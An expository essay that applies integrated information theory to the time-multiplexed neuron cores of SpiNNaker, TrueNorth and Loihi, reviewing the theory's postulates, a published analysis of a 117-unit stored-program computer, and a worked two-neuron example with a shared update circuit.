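# Time-multiplexed neuron cores in SpiNNaker, TrueNorth and Loihi under integrated information theory

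## What the chips share and what integrated information theory measures

Neuromorphic chips are processors that imitate some features of the brain. They have many small cores, each with its own memory close by, that exchange brief signals called spikes. SpiNNaker (from the University of Manchester), TrueNorth (from IBM) and Loihi (from Intel) are three of the best-known digital ones. In these chips, a single core simulates hundreds of neurons by using one circuit, or one small processor, to update their stored states one after another, rather than having a separate circuit for each neuron. Engineers call this time-multiplexing.

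Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi and colleagues have developed through four main versions. It ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, not to what the system computes. Sharing a circuit among neurons may therefore matter a great deal under IIT, though it would be an engineering detail under a theory based only on computation. If one circuit does the work of 256 neurons in turn, IIT's rules might identify 256 neurons, one circuit, or something else. There seems to be no published calculation of integrated information for any of the three chips, so applying the theory to them requires working from its general rules.

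### One circuit, many neurons

Designers share circuits because a processing core runs so much faster than a biological neuron that it can stand in for several (Yousefzadeh, 2025, *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*). Biological neurons work on a scale of milliseconds, and a circuit clocked at, for example, 100 megahertz goes through 100,000 cycles in one millisecond. If 256 neurons share the circuit, each gets about 390 of those cycles, which is plenty for a few additions and a comparison.

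Sharing one circuit among many neurons mainly saves area. Frenkel, Bol and Indiveri (2021), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Approaches for the Design of Neuromorphic Processing Systems*, put the saving at one to three orders of magnitude compared with a design that builds every neuron separately. Sharing also lowers maximum throughput, which seldom matters unless the chip has to run much faster than biological time. Its effect on power is mixed. It reduces static power, because separate circuits leak current even when idle, but it adds dynamic power, because a shared circuit has to fetch each neuron's state from memory and write it back. Yousefzadeh therefore treats the number of neurons per circuit as a trade-off, in which raising the number saves area but reduces speed and energy efficiency. According to Frenkel and colleagues, nearly all digital designs use some degree of sharing.

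These chips usually simulate some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose main variable is the membrane potential. Incoming spikes raise or lower the potential, a leak draws it back towards rest, and when it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and the potential resets. A simulated neuron is therefore a small set of stored numbers: the present potential, the threshold, the leak, and the weights of the incoming connections.

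Time in the simulated network advances in ticks, and a generic core updates each of its neurons once per tick. A counter, the sequencer, starts at neuron 0. The shared update circuit reads that neuron's potential from memory, adds the weights of the spikes that have arrived for it, subtracts the leak and compares the result with the threshold. If the result is below the threshold, the circuit writes it back to memory as the new potential. Otherwise, the circuit writes the reset value and sends a message that neuron 0 has fired. The sequencer then moves on to neuron 1, and the same logic gates perform the same operations on that neuron's values. After neuron 255, the core idles until the next tick.

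*Spiking Neural Networks Hardware Implementations and Challenges* (2020), a survey, describes this as the usual arrangement in digital designs and notes that one network time step then takes several clock cycles. *MorphIC* (2019) presents a chip in which a spike from within the chip, rather than a regular tick, starts a round of updates. The controller then performs one synaptic operation for each of the core's 512 neurons in turn, whose states are stored in local memory.

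The wires between cores are shared as well, so a bare pulse could not be traced to the neuron that fired. In a brain, a pulse needs no label because each neuron has its own axon. As Yousefzadeh explains, each spike leaving a core must therefore carry the identity of its source. It travels as a small packet of data that routers pass along and the destination core decodes. One simulated neuron connects to another through an entry in a routing table and a weight in memory, rather than through a wire running between them.

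Some chips give every neuron its own hardware. The prototype in *A scalable multi-core architecture with heterogeneous memory structures* (2017) has four cores of 256 neurons each, with parallel analog circuits for the neurons and synapses. A neuron's state is an electrical quantity in its own circuit, and all 256 states in a core can change at once. The drawback, as Indiveri and Sandamirskaya note in *The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents* (2019), is that the chip's area grows with the number of neurons. They contrast this approach with shared circuits, as in TrueNorth and Loihi, which must move state variables to and from memory at every update and need a clock even to implement the leak. Analog designs can share circuits too. Frenkel and colleagues list some that time-multiplex, and one that shares its synapse circuits but gives each neuron a circuit of its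 own.

### Intervening on a system

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) begin with experience and list the properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience. An experience exists for itself, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. The theory's postulates require the physical system that supports the experience to have a counterpart to each property. They hold that the postulates are jointly necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Many people reject that claim, but the theory's procedure is explicit enough to apply to a circuit diagram.

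In this procedure, "physical" means having cause–effect power. Something must be able to affect the unit, and the unit must be able to affect something. The analyst tests this by manipulating units and observing the result. Because the system may never enter most of its possible states in normal operation, the analyst forces it into each one in turn and records the probability of every next state. These probabilities form the transition probability matrix, which all later steps use.

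A simple example has three units, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1. A is a latch that keeps its value. At each step, B copies A and C copies B. The transition matrix has eight rows and eight columns, but because the chain is deterministic, it reduces to a short list.

| Present state (A B C) | Next state, with probability 1 |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 000 |
| 010 | 001 |
| 011 | 001 |
| 100 | 110 |
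| 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 111 |

Intrinsicality, the first of the five postulates, requires that a system have cause–effect power over itself; its effects on its surroundings don't count. The analyst therefore chooses a candidate set of units and treats everything outside it as background conditions. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) holds the background fixed in its actual present state. The 2023 version of the theory does the same when calculating effects. When calculating causes, it uses the present state of the set and background together to work out how probable each earlier background state was, and weights the calculation by those probabilities. In both versions, the outside units add no power of their own to the set.

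The information postulate requires that this power be specific, so the present state must specify one particular next state and one particular past state. For each possible next state, the measure multiplies its probability given the present state by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that probability to chance, where chance is the average probability over all present states. The next state with the highest product is the effect state. If the chain is in state 111, it will certainly be in 111 at the next step. Only two of the eight possible present states lead there, so chance is 1/4 and the product is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 ibits (intrinsic bits). The value on the cause side is only 1 ibit, because the past state could have been either 110 or 111, each with probability 1/2.

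The measure falls with randomness, which spreads one present state over several futures, and with what the theory calls degeneracy, where several pasts lead to one present. Marshall and colleagues show the size of both effects in a system of four deterministic units that scores 4 ibits on both the cause side and the effect side. When they made one unit noisy, so that it behaved as expected only 60% of the time, both values fell to 1.95. When they instead made one unit duplicate another's behaviour, the cause side fell to 1.5 and the effect side to 3. Digital logic is about as deterministic as engineers can make it, which favours a higher score in this version of the theory, although a later revision of the measure reverses that.

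### Cuts, and why one-way influence yields zero

The chain in state 111 therefore has some power over itself. The integration postulate adds the requirement that it exert this power as one whole. To test this, the analyst divides the set into parts and cuts connections between them. A cut replaces a signal with noise: the receiving unit behaves as though the sender were equally likely to be in any of its states. Then one recalculates the probability of the effect state and measures the loss:

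φ = p(s′ | s) · log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s) ]

Here s is the present state, s′ is the effect state, and p_cut is the probability that remains after the cut. If the cut makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and φ is 0. If the cut lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2, φ is 1. If the cut raises the probability, the 2023 version sets the result to 0. A matching formula measures the loss on the cause side, and the value for the cut is the lower of the two. The theory uses the lower value because of a principle that Albantakis and colleagues state as "nothing exists more than the least it exists". Under this principle, a set that is one whole only in its effects, or only in its causes, does not count as one whole.

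By the same principle, a set is only as integrated as its weakest point, so system integrated information, written φs, is the loss across the cut that matters least. Splitting off a single unit severs few connections and would often cause the smallest loss for that reason alone. The analyst therefore divides each loss by the largest loss that a cut of that kind could cause, which equals the number of possible connections it severs, and picks the cut with the lowest ratio. φs is the loss at that cut before this division.

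Marshall and colleagues used a system of four noisy units to show how strongly the pattern of connections affects integrated information. With symmetrical connections, integrated information was 48.1% of the system's intrinsic information. The share was 21.2% when connections were strong within two pairs and weak between them, and 10.0% when three units were strongly connected to each other but only weakly to the fourth.

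In the chain, φs is zero because it is determined by the least damaging cut, and some cuts do no damage. Cutting the connection from A to B makes B's next value equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability of reaching 111 then drops from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit. Cutting the connection from B to C causes the same loss. But a cut can also apply in one direction only, and a cut from B and C to A removes nothing, because no connections run that way. The probability of 111 stays at 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Cutting C's outputs to A and B also changes nothing, because C has none.

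Marshall and colleagues explain why integrated information theory allows a cut in a direction where no connection exists. Suppose a part receives input from the rest of a system but sends nothing back. A cut in both directions would register a loss, so the part would seem to belong to the system. But the part has no effect on the next state of anything else, so the system cannot be specifying its effects as a whole that includes it. Only a one-way cut, from the part to the rest, reveals this, because it registers no loss.

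In general, φs is zero unless the set is strongly connected, meaning that every unit can be reached from every other by following the connections in their direction. If the latch in the chain is replaced with a unit that copies C, the three units form a ring. Every permitted cut then severs at least one working connection and removes at least 1 ibit, so φs is above zero.

The return path must also lie inside the candidate set. If the set contains only A and B from this ring, A still influences B within it, but B can reach A only through C, which is now background and causally inert. The pair therefore has φs = 0 although a loop passes through both. A chip has many loops that run from a core out to the routers and back, and they count only for candidate sets that include everything on their path.

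### Complexes, Φ and grain

Many overlapping sets of units in a system can have φs above zero, but under IIT's exclusion postulate only one of them can be conscious. In a three-unit example, Albantakis and colleagues find φs = 0.13 for the full trio, 0.17 for one pair within it and 0.04 for one member of that pair alone. The pair has the highest φs, so the other two sets are excluded. A set whose φs exceeds that of every overlapping set is called a complex, and under IIT only complexes can be conscious.

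After the first complex is found, the search continues among the remaining units until the whole system is divided into non-overlapping sets. Marshall and colleagues applied this search to eight units and found three complexes: a cluster of five (0.12), a noisy pair (0.06), and a single unit with a strong connection to itself, which had the highest value (0.49). Evidently, size and visible activity do not determine which set has the highest value. By the same rule, the latch A in the chain is a complex without B and C, because A's value fixes its own next value and theirs do not.

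φs decides whether a set is one thing. The quantity of consciousness is a separate number, Φ (capital phi), and it comes from the composition postulate. Once the analyst has found a complex, every subset of its units has to go through a similar test. A subset that irreducibly specifies a cause and an effect within the complex contributes a causal distinction. Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same state contribute relations. Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the distinctions and relations.

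φs and Φ can come far apart. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the preprint of the same paper, compare networks of six units. A ring in which each unit copies its neighbour, with a little noise, is a complex with φs = 1.74, but it has only distinctions of single units and few relations among them, and its Φ is 7.65. A lattice of the same size, with varied connections, specifies 24 distinctions and more than 600,000 relations. Its Φ is 6,747. A loop in the wiring is thus enough to get a positive φs and nowhere near enough to get a large Φ.

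All these numbers presuppose a decision about what the units are, and how long a step is. This is the grain of the analysis. In a brain the units might be molecules, neurons or whole regions, and a step might last microseconds or seconds. IIT does not leave the choice to convenience: the right grain is the one at which φs reaches its maximum. Larger units built from smaller ones are admissible only if each is itself more irreducible than anything one could make from its parts, since otherwise an analyst could conjure a whole out of loose pieces. (The full rules for such macro units are more involved.)

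The description of a neuron core depends unusually strongly on the grain chosen. From one clock cycle to the next, the hardware consists of memory cells that mostly hold their values and one circuit that works on a single neuron's numbers. Over a whole tick, 256 neuron states all seem to change together, each depending on the spikes of the others. An engineer can use either description as needed, but under the exclusion postulate at most one of them can be the grain of a complex that spans the core. Whether the tick-level description qualifies depends on its φs.

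### Silent units and running programs

Most neurons are silent most of the time; Yousefzadeh gives 1 to 10% as the usual share of active neurons in the brain. In IIT, silent units still add to the measure of causal power, provided that they could have fired, because a unit that is off constrains the next state of the system just as a unit that is on does.

In their preprint, Albantakis and colleagues test this on a network of five units. When unit E is on, the network is a complex with 21 distinctions and Φ = 10.79. When E is off but in working order, which they call inactive, the complex still has all five units and Φ is somewhat higher. When they fix E permanently in the off state, which they call inactivated, its momentary value is the same, but the complex shrinks to four units with 14 distinctions and Φ falls to 3.31. A simulated neuron that waits in memory for its turn is silent, but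 whether it is merely inactive depends on what its stored bits could do to other parts of the core during the step under analysis, so the answer can change with the grain.

All of this applies to units that someone could manipulate physically, not to what a program represents, so functionally equivalent systems can differ in integrated information. The preprint illustrates this with three small devices, each built from three binary units, that count eight input signals and then produce an output. The devices are indistinguishable from outside and pass through the same cycle of eight global states, but their units are connected differently. Two of the devices are complexes with φs = 2, one with Φ = 21.01 and the other with Φ = 3.64. In the third, one unit influences the other two and receives nothing back, so the device as a whole has φs = 0 and splits into two smaller complexes.

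Integrated information theory does not attribute a brain's causal structure to a simulation of that brain. Tononi and Koch compare this in *Consciousness* (2014) to simulating a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The theory still applies to the computer itself, as it does to anything else, and its published analysis of a computer is an analysis of logic gates. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that the theory's conclusion about such a machine does not depend on the software it runs. It also allows that a silicon brain could be conscious as people are, if its physical causal structure were close enough to that of a natural brain. The relevant evidence about a core is therefore how its memory cells, update circuit and sequencer affect one another when someone intervenes on them, not that its designers read 256 numbers in its memory as membrane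 potentials.

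## The conventional computer: the theory's published test case

IIT's proponents have analysed one complete digital machine in this way. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues designed a small stored-program computer out of Boolean units, which are either on or off and follow fixed logical rules. They used it to simulate a system of four units, then worked out the cause–effect structure of both systems. The computer goes through the same sequence of states as the four units, yet as a whole it has φs = 0. A neuron core shares several kinds of part with this computer, so it is useful to know which parts make its φs zero.

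### A suspicion from 2014

In the abstract of their 2014 preprint, *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch claimed that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even while running a faithful simulation of the human brain. Nobody published the calculation for another ten years. The journal version, from 2015, is more cautious in its main text and explains how one would check the claim. The analyst has to start from the computer's real physical components, such as its transistors, rather than the neurons that the program represents, and then follow the usual steps.

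Tononi and Koch gave no calculation for an actual computer. They wrote that they "suspect" it would break down into many mini-complexes of low Φ because digital circuitry has small fan-in and fan-out, meaning that each gate receives signals from only a few others and sends its own to only a few. They thought such circuitry probably has the most cause–effect power at the speed of the computer's clock, which is far faster than the events in the simulated brain.

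Other writers reported the suspicion as a definite conclusion. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and Koch hold that a digitally simulated brain would not be conscious, whatever program the computer ran. The paper describes this as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, since it denies consciousness to a conventional computer regardless of its functional architecture and behaviour. Albantakis and colleagues are less categorical, writing that a computer might emulate everything a conscious person does without experiencing anything, "or at least anything resembling" human experience in quantity and quality. They need the qualification because the theory attributes a small amount of consciousness to each of the mini-complexes.

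### A computer of 117 units

Four of the 2024 paper's seven authors describe the machine again in a 2025 research proposal, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues). The system to be simulated, called the target, has four binary units named P, Q, R and S. It is deterministic, so its transition table gives one next state for each of its 16 possible states.

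The computer has 117 units and resembles a von Neumann machine, the standard design in which a stored program controls how a circuit processes data. Data registers P′, Q′, R′ and S′ hold the present state of the simulation. Program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table as a pattern of bits. A multiplexer, a switch that passes on the input chosen by a selecting signal, combines the state with the table. Buffers hold the result until the data registers are ready for it. A clock produces regular pulses, and frequency dividers turn these into slower ones that time the rest of the machine.

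Suppose the target is in state 1011 and its table gives 0110 as the next state. The target makes this change in a single update. In the computer, the data registers start at 1, 0, 1 and 1. These values and the stored table reach the multiplexer, which produces the entry for 1011. The buffers hold this result, 0110, because if a register changed too early, the multiplexer would be working on a mixture of old and new values. After eight hardware updates, the clock signal lets the registers change, and 0110 replaces 1011. Anyone who looked at the registers only at every eighth update would see the target's sequence of states for as long as the machine ran.

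The test case involves two transition tables. The small one describes the target, and the computer stores it as data. The large one describes the computer itself and has 2¹¹⁷ rows (about 1.7 × 10³⁵), one for each combination of values an analyst could in principle give its 117 binary units. Each bit of the stored program is the value of some unit, so loading another program moves the computer to a different row of the large table without changing the table.

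### Twenty-four fragments

All four target units belong to a single complex, with many distinctions and relations and a high Φ for such a small system. The computer as a whole has φs = 0. A search of its parts found 24 complexes, each with few distinctions, few relations and a Φ of 6 or less. Because complexes cannot overlap, these 24 contain fewer than five units each on average. By comparison, one of the three-unit counting devices that Albantakis and colleagues analysed has a Φ of 21.01. Under the theory, the 24 values cannot be added together, because the complexes do not form a single whole that could have the total. Marshall and colleagues report that this break-up holds across the computer's states.

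Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate a new target, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110. In this cellular automaton, each cell's next value depends on its current value and its two neighbours' values. A cell becomes 0 if the three values are 111, 100 or 000, and otherwise it becomes 1. Although the rule is simple, a long enough row of such cells can carry out any computation. Simulating the new target only requires rewriting the stored table. If the four cells form a ring, for example, the entry for 0001 has to be 0011.

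The second target has a substantially different cause–effect structure from the first, but the structures in the computer remain "simple and stereotyped", in the words of the 2025 proposal. This is expected, because a new program changes the computer's state but not its transition matrix, and the result already holds across states.

The proposal calls the two comparisons a double dissociation. The first target and the computer have the same function but different structures. When the computer switches from one program to the other, its function changes but its structure stays nearly the same. The first comparison was not new, since the three counting devices had already shown that functionally equivalent systems can differ in Φ. The second adds that a general-purpose machine keeps the same causal structure whatever it simulates, so better software would make no difference. In their abstract,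 Findlay and colleagues extend this to human behaviour, and "possibly" to a computer that simulates the neurons of a human brain.

### Why the computer comes apart

A table with 10³⁵ rows is too large to write out, but a single cut that removes nothing is enough to show that φs = 0, and one can often find such a cut on the circuit diagram. In an ordinary design, the clock sends pulses to the registers and receives nothing from them, so a cut from the registers to the clock removes nothing. Any set that contains both therefore has φs = 0. The 2025 proposal gives other reasons for the break-up: modular construction, bottlenecks and, at coarser grains, units that do not line up with the simulated function. But under the rule for one-way cuts, a clock with no return connection would be enough on its own to give the whole computer φs = 0.

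Tononi and Koch use a related argument in *Consciousness* for feed-forward networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. The first layer takes its state entirely from outside, so it cannot be part of a complex with the others. Once it is removed from the candidate set, the same is true of the second layer, and so on through the network. One can remove parts of a computer in the same way. Without the clock, the first frequency divider has no input from any remaining part, so it is removed too. The program is removed next if the calculation reads it but never overwrites it. Each removed part may still be a tiny complex by itself, as the latch in the three-unit chain was.

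The remaining components form a loop in which the data registers feed the multiplexer, the multiplexer feeds the buffers, and the buffers feed the data registers. The argument from one-way influence therefore does not apply to them, and φs for some set within the loop could be above zero.

Marshall and colleagues use "bottleneck" to mean a centralised pathway or component through which causal interactions have to pass. In the computer, the multiplexer is a bottleneck because P′ can influence the next value of Q′ only through it.

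An invented example shows how a narrow connection can split a system into separate complexes. Two groups of 20 deterministic units are densely connected internally, but only one wire runs from each group to the other, and the unit at the end of that wire copies the unit at its start. Cutting the wire from the first group to the second makes the copying unit equally likely to take either value next, a loss of 1 ibit. A cut between the groups severs 400 possible connections, so the loss is 1/400 of the maximum. Splitting off one well-connected unit might also lose an ibit or more, but that cut severs only 39 possible connections in one direction, so the loss is at least ten times as large a fraction of its maximum. The cut between the groups will therefore determine φs for the 40 units together, which can be no more than 1 ibit. Neither group has such a narrow connection inside it, so each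 is likely to have a higher φs than the combined system. By exclusion, the two groups would then be separate complexes, and the 40 units together would not be one.

Tononi and Koch used an earlier version of the measure to analyse a schematic network in which five small complexes interact to form a larger system. Each small complex had a value of 0.19, while the larger system had only 0.03.

A one-way connection reduces φs to zero, while a bottleneck leaves it above zero but low enough that smaller sets have higher values. A neuromorphic chip designer who added a return connection to the clock would therefore fix the one-way connection but not the bottleneck.

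IIT's proponents apply the same reasoning to the brain. The cerebellum contains more neurons than the cortex, yet consciousness does not seem to depend on it. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to its highly modular, feed-forward circuits, which can perform complex computations but have little connection with one another. This gives IIT's conclusion about computers some indirect support, since the theorists did not invent the principle for machines. But a conclusion about multiplexers goes far beyond an observation about patients with cerebellar damage, and nobody has an independent way of checking it.

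### Looking at the computer more coarsely

A natural reply is that the computer should not be described as 117 separate units updated at the finest time step. Engineers think in terms of registers and processing units, and treat each as a black box. If the four data registers are taken as the units and eight hardware updates as one step, the computer's transitions match every row of the target's table. Described this way, the computer seems to have the same causal structure as the target.

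Marshall and colleagues reply that coarser grains do not rescue the computer, for two reasons. The larger units that pass the theory's own tests do not line up with the parts that matter for the simulated function, and the bottlenecks still prevent a complex with high Φ. The registers look like good units only because the analyst has left out the circuit that connects them. P′ by itself can hold a bit but cannot compute one. For its next value it depends on the multiplexer and the stored table, as do Q′, R′ and S′, and no way of grouping the 117 units gives each register a multiplexer of its own. (The rules for macro units, which decide how far one may hide such a shared part inside a larger unit, are easier to follow in a smaller circuit.)

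The 117 units can be grouped in far too many ways to test each one. The conclusion about coarser grains therefore rests more on the machine's design than on a search, so a machine with a different design would need its own argument.

### From a toy to a real computer

Marshall and colleagues extend their argument from 117 units to modern processors, which have billions of transistors, by arguing that one could enlarge the same computer without limit until it could simulate any target to any precision. The features that break it up would remain at every size, so its cause–effect structure would stay simple however sophisticated its functions became. *What we are is more than what we do* reached a similar conclusion in 2021, but said only that a physical computer would "likely" break down into parts without meaningful causal structure.

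This argument is convincing for enlarged copies of the toy, because a longer program and more data registers add no return path to the clock and put more traffic through the same multiplexer. Commercial processors differ from the toy in more than size. They have several cores that exchange signals, and many adjust their clock speed to load and temperature, so some influence does run back to the clock. These return paths are narrow and would probably leave φs very low for the processor as a whole, but that is an estimate, unlike the calculated value of zero for the 117-unit machine.

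The result also depends on IIT. A functionalist can accept all the numbers and conclude that they measure something other than consciousness. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defends the use of such small models but concedes that they do not settle the dispute. It predicts that the answer will come from how well each theory explains human consciousness, not from more sophisticated artificial systems. The 117-unit computer does show clearly what IIT implies about a certain kind of machine, which is all one needs from it to apply the theory to a chip.

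### The exception for neuromorphic designs

Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to classical, von Neumann-style machines with a modular construction. They suggest that neuromorphic and quantum systems may be richer substrates for integrated information. *The Problem with Phi*, an earlier critique of the theory, attributes to Tononi and Koch the claim that a neuromorphic device would be conscious if its connectivity and dynamics were similar to the brain's, while an emulation of the brain on a von Neumann computer would not be. A chip does not meet that condition merely because its manufacturer calls it neuromorphic.

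Marshall and colleagues are less guarded in their 2025 proposal, where they write that neuromorphic architectures "lack such bottlenecks" and that their distributed, parallel organisation is more favourable to integrated information. They also note that the bottlenecks in the 117-unit computer allowed shortcuts that made the analysis feasible, so a machine without bottlenecks would require the full calculation. They therefore want to develop approximations first and measure their errors on small networks where the exact value of φs is available. Other methods would estimate φs from a random sample of states and cuts, with a confidence interval, or test the hypothesis that it is zero.

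They would then model a neuromorphic computer, program it to reproduce a simple target, and look for complexes at several grains. The machine might have hardly any cause–effect structure, a rich one unrelated to the target's, or a rich one that resembles the target's. This is still a plan, written for a prize competition, and the sentence about bottlenecks is a premise of that plan, not a finding.

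They name BrainScaleS, a European system in which analog circuits physically model the neurons, as a suitable platform. Each neuron there has its own hardware, so the premise is at least plausible for the neurons themselves. In a time-multiplexed core, by contrast, the memory of neuron states corresponds to the 117-unit computer's data registers, the stored weights and thresholds to its program, the shared update circuit to its multiplexer, and the sequencer, roughly, to its frequency dividers. A chip runs many such cores in parallel, which has no counterpart in the 117-unit computer. But within each core, one simulated neuron can affect another only through the shared circuit, which is a bottleneck by the proposal's own definition. This casts doubt on whether SpiNNaker, TrueNorth and Loihi "lack such bottlenecks", since every one of their cores is built around one.

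## Two neurons on one shared circuit: a worked example

The parts of a neuron core resemble those of the 117-unit computer, but that resemblance is not enough to calculate φs. A two-neuron network is enough, because its circuit is small enough to trace every connection. The network below has two versions, one with a separate physical unit for each neuron and one with a shared update circuit. Both circuits are invented for this example, but the formulas and rules are the published ones.

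### A separate unit for each neuron

The two neurons, A and B, are each one physical unit with two states, on (1) and off (0). At every step, each neuron copies the other's previous state with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite state.

| Present state (A B) | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
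| 10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

When both neurons are on, the effect state is 11, which follows with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Cutting the connection from A to B makes B equally likely to be on or off next, so the probability of 11 drops to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The loss is 0.81 · log₂(0.81/0.45), or about 0.69 ibits. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to 0.25, and the loss is 0.81 · log₂(0.81/0.25), or about 1.37 ibits. The table is symmetric, so the cause side gives the same figures.

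In integrated information theory, φs is measured over the cut with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it severs. Here cuts tie, because a loss of 0.69 over one connection and a loss of 1.37 over two give the same ratio. In the paper that defines φs, Marshall and colleagues break such ties by taking the cut with the larger φs, as an extension of the principle that what exists is what exists the most. The pair therefore has φs = 1.37.

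Later published values fit this reading. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) reports φs values of 1.004 and 1.118 for two symmetric pairs of units that roughly copy each other. Cutting a single connection removes at most 1 ibit, so both values must come from two-way cuts. In a symmetric pair, a two-way cut always removes exactly twice as much as a one-way cut, so those pairs were ties as well.

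Neither neuron alone has any power over itself, since A's next value depends only on B and B's only on A. The pair is therefore a complex, because no overlapping candidate has as much integrated information. Breaking the tie the other way would give 0.69, and the pair would still be a complex.

### The same network on a shared circuit

The shared version has seven binary units. Two registers hold the present states of A and B. One update circuit does the copying, with the same 10% chance of error, and two buffers store its results until both are ready. The last two units are the bits of a sequencer, which repeatedly counts through the four hardware steps that make up one tick, whatever the other units do.

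| Hardware step | What changes | What keeps its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The circuit copies B's register, with noise | Both registers, both buffers |
| 2 | A's buffer copies the circuit; the circuit copies A's register, with noise | Both registers, B's buffer |
| 3 | B's buffer copies the circuit | Both registers, A's buffer, the circuit |
| 4 | Each register copies its own buffer | Both buffers, the circuit |

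Suppose A is on and B is off. In step 1 the circuit copies B's register and, unless an error occurs, becomes 0. In step 2 that 0 moves into A's buffer while the circuit copies A's register and becomes 1. In step 3 the 1 moves into B's buffer. In step 4 both registers change together, taking the network from 10 to 01, which is also the most probable transition for the dedicated pair. As in the 117-unit computer, the buffers keep the circuit from working on a mixture of old and new values.

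### One hardware step at a time

The shortest time step available is one hardware step. We first treat the sequencer as a background condition outside the candidate set, fixed in its actual state, which we take to be the state for step 1. Among the other five units, only the connection from B's register to the update circuit is then active. Both registers and both buffers keep their values. Cutting every connection into A's register therefore changes nothing, so any set that contains A's register and at least one other unit has φs = 0.

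In step 2, the active connections form a chain from A's register through the circuit to A's buffer. Step 3 has one active connection, from the circuit to B's buffer, and step 4 has two separate ones, from the buffers to the registers. None of these patterns contains a loop, so every set of two or more of these five units has φs = 0 at every hardware step.

Over a whole tick, the connections do form a loop from A's register through the circuit and B's buffer to B's register, then back through the circuit and A's buffer. But only one part of the loop is active at a time, so an analysis that looks one hardware step ahead from the present state never includes the whole loop.

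Only single registers are left. A register that keeps its value has 1 ibit of power over itself. But φs is the lower of the cause side and the effect side, so the register must have kept its value in the last step and be about to keep it in the next. A's register meets this condition at steps 2 and 3, but not at step 1, when the previous step has just overwritten it, or at step 4, when the buffer is about to overwrite it. At any moment two or three of the five units count as single-unit complexes, and the set changes during the tick. Whether a single unit can count at all also depends on a software setting. The code for *Intrinsic units*, in CSC-UW's *Marshall-Intrinsic-Units* repository, turns on a non-default option that lets single units with self-connections have integrated information.

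When the sequencer is added to the set, the loop among the registers, buffers and circuit no longer depends on a fixed outside state. But none of those five units influences the sequencer, so φs is zero for any set that contains both a sequencer bit and one of the five, as with the clock of an ordinary computer.

*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2016) provides a precedent for this argument in a nine-element model of the fission yeast cell cycle. One element, SK, starts cell division and receives no feedback from the others. The paper concludes that any system that includes SK is reducible, and that a system with a positive value can be found only with SK in the background. The yeast model contains such a system because its other eight elements are strongly connected at every step, but the shared circuit contains none.

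The sequencer's own two bits, however, depend on each other if the sequencer is a ring counter, a common kind of two-bit counter. The first bit copies the second, and the second takes the opposite of the first. Both are deterministic, and the same formula and tie rule give them φs = 2. The counter is then the most integrated part of the circuit, and it scores higher than the two neurons do when each has its own unit.

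More neurons would not help, because each one adds a register and a buffer that keep their values for almost the whole tick, and the live connections at any one step still run in one direction.

### A sequencer that waits

The zero for sets that include the sequencer depends on the sequencer running freely. Some hardware instead advances only when the previous operation has finished. We can model this by adding an eighth unit, a ready bit that the update circuit influences, and letting the sequencer advance only while the bit is on. Even if the bit always comes on in normal operation, forcing it off would stop the sequencer.

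Cutting the connections from the other units to the sequencer now causes a loss, so the argument from one-way influence no longer applies, and φs for all eight units together may be above zero. The units are still only loosely connected. In a step where A's register keeps its value, cutting all seven possible connections into the register makes it behave as though the sequencer were at a random step. Only one step in four overwrites the register, and half of those overwrites leave its value unchanged. The probability that the register keeps its value therefore falls from 1 to 7/8, a loss of at most 0.19 ibits out of a possible 7, or less than 3% of the maximum. The weakest cut in the dedicated pair causes a loss of 69% of its maximum. In a core with 256 neurons, a random step would overwrite a given register even more rarely, so the percentage would be lower still.

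Even a positive value would not be enough, because the exclusion postulate requires the eight units to score higher than every set that overlaps them, including sets that contain the sequencer's own bits. The question is therefore open if the sequencer waits, and only a calculation for the particular circuit could answer it.

### The whole tick as one step

An engineer could fairly object that nobody thinks about a core one hardware step at a time. If the registers are read only at the start of each tick, they follow exactly the transition table above, including the errors. With that table, the formulas give the shared version φs = 1.37, the same as the dedicated pair. The same possibility came up with the 117-unit computer, but this circuit is small enough to test it against the rules.

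Albantakis and colleagues define a macro unit as a set of micro units and a mapping from their states to the macro unit's state. Much depends on which groupings are allowed, and the published rules on that have changed over ten years.

*Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) followed up an earlier finding that causal power can be stronger at a coarse grain than at a fine one. Its macro units were averages, like temperature or pressure, so every micro state with the same average had to map to the same macro state. Two micro units could therefore form a macro unit that is on when both are on, but not one that follows the second unit and ignores the first. Averaging suits a group of similar, noisy units, but not a neuron core, where A's register matters at the start of a tick and the value left in the buffer beside it does not.

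Marshall and colleagues therefore added black boxes in their 2016 paper. The state of a black box is the state of one output element at one moment, and everything else is hidden inside. Their model is a biological neuron, whose synapses, cell body and axon hillock are hidden, so that only the presence or absence of a spike is visible from outside. Every element in the box must contribute to the output, and no element may belong to two boxes. They defend the second condition by arguing, from the philosophy of computation, that if parts could overlap freely, one could describe almost any physical system as performing any computation.

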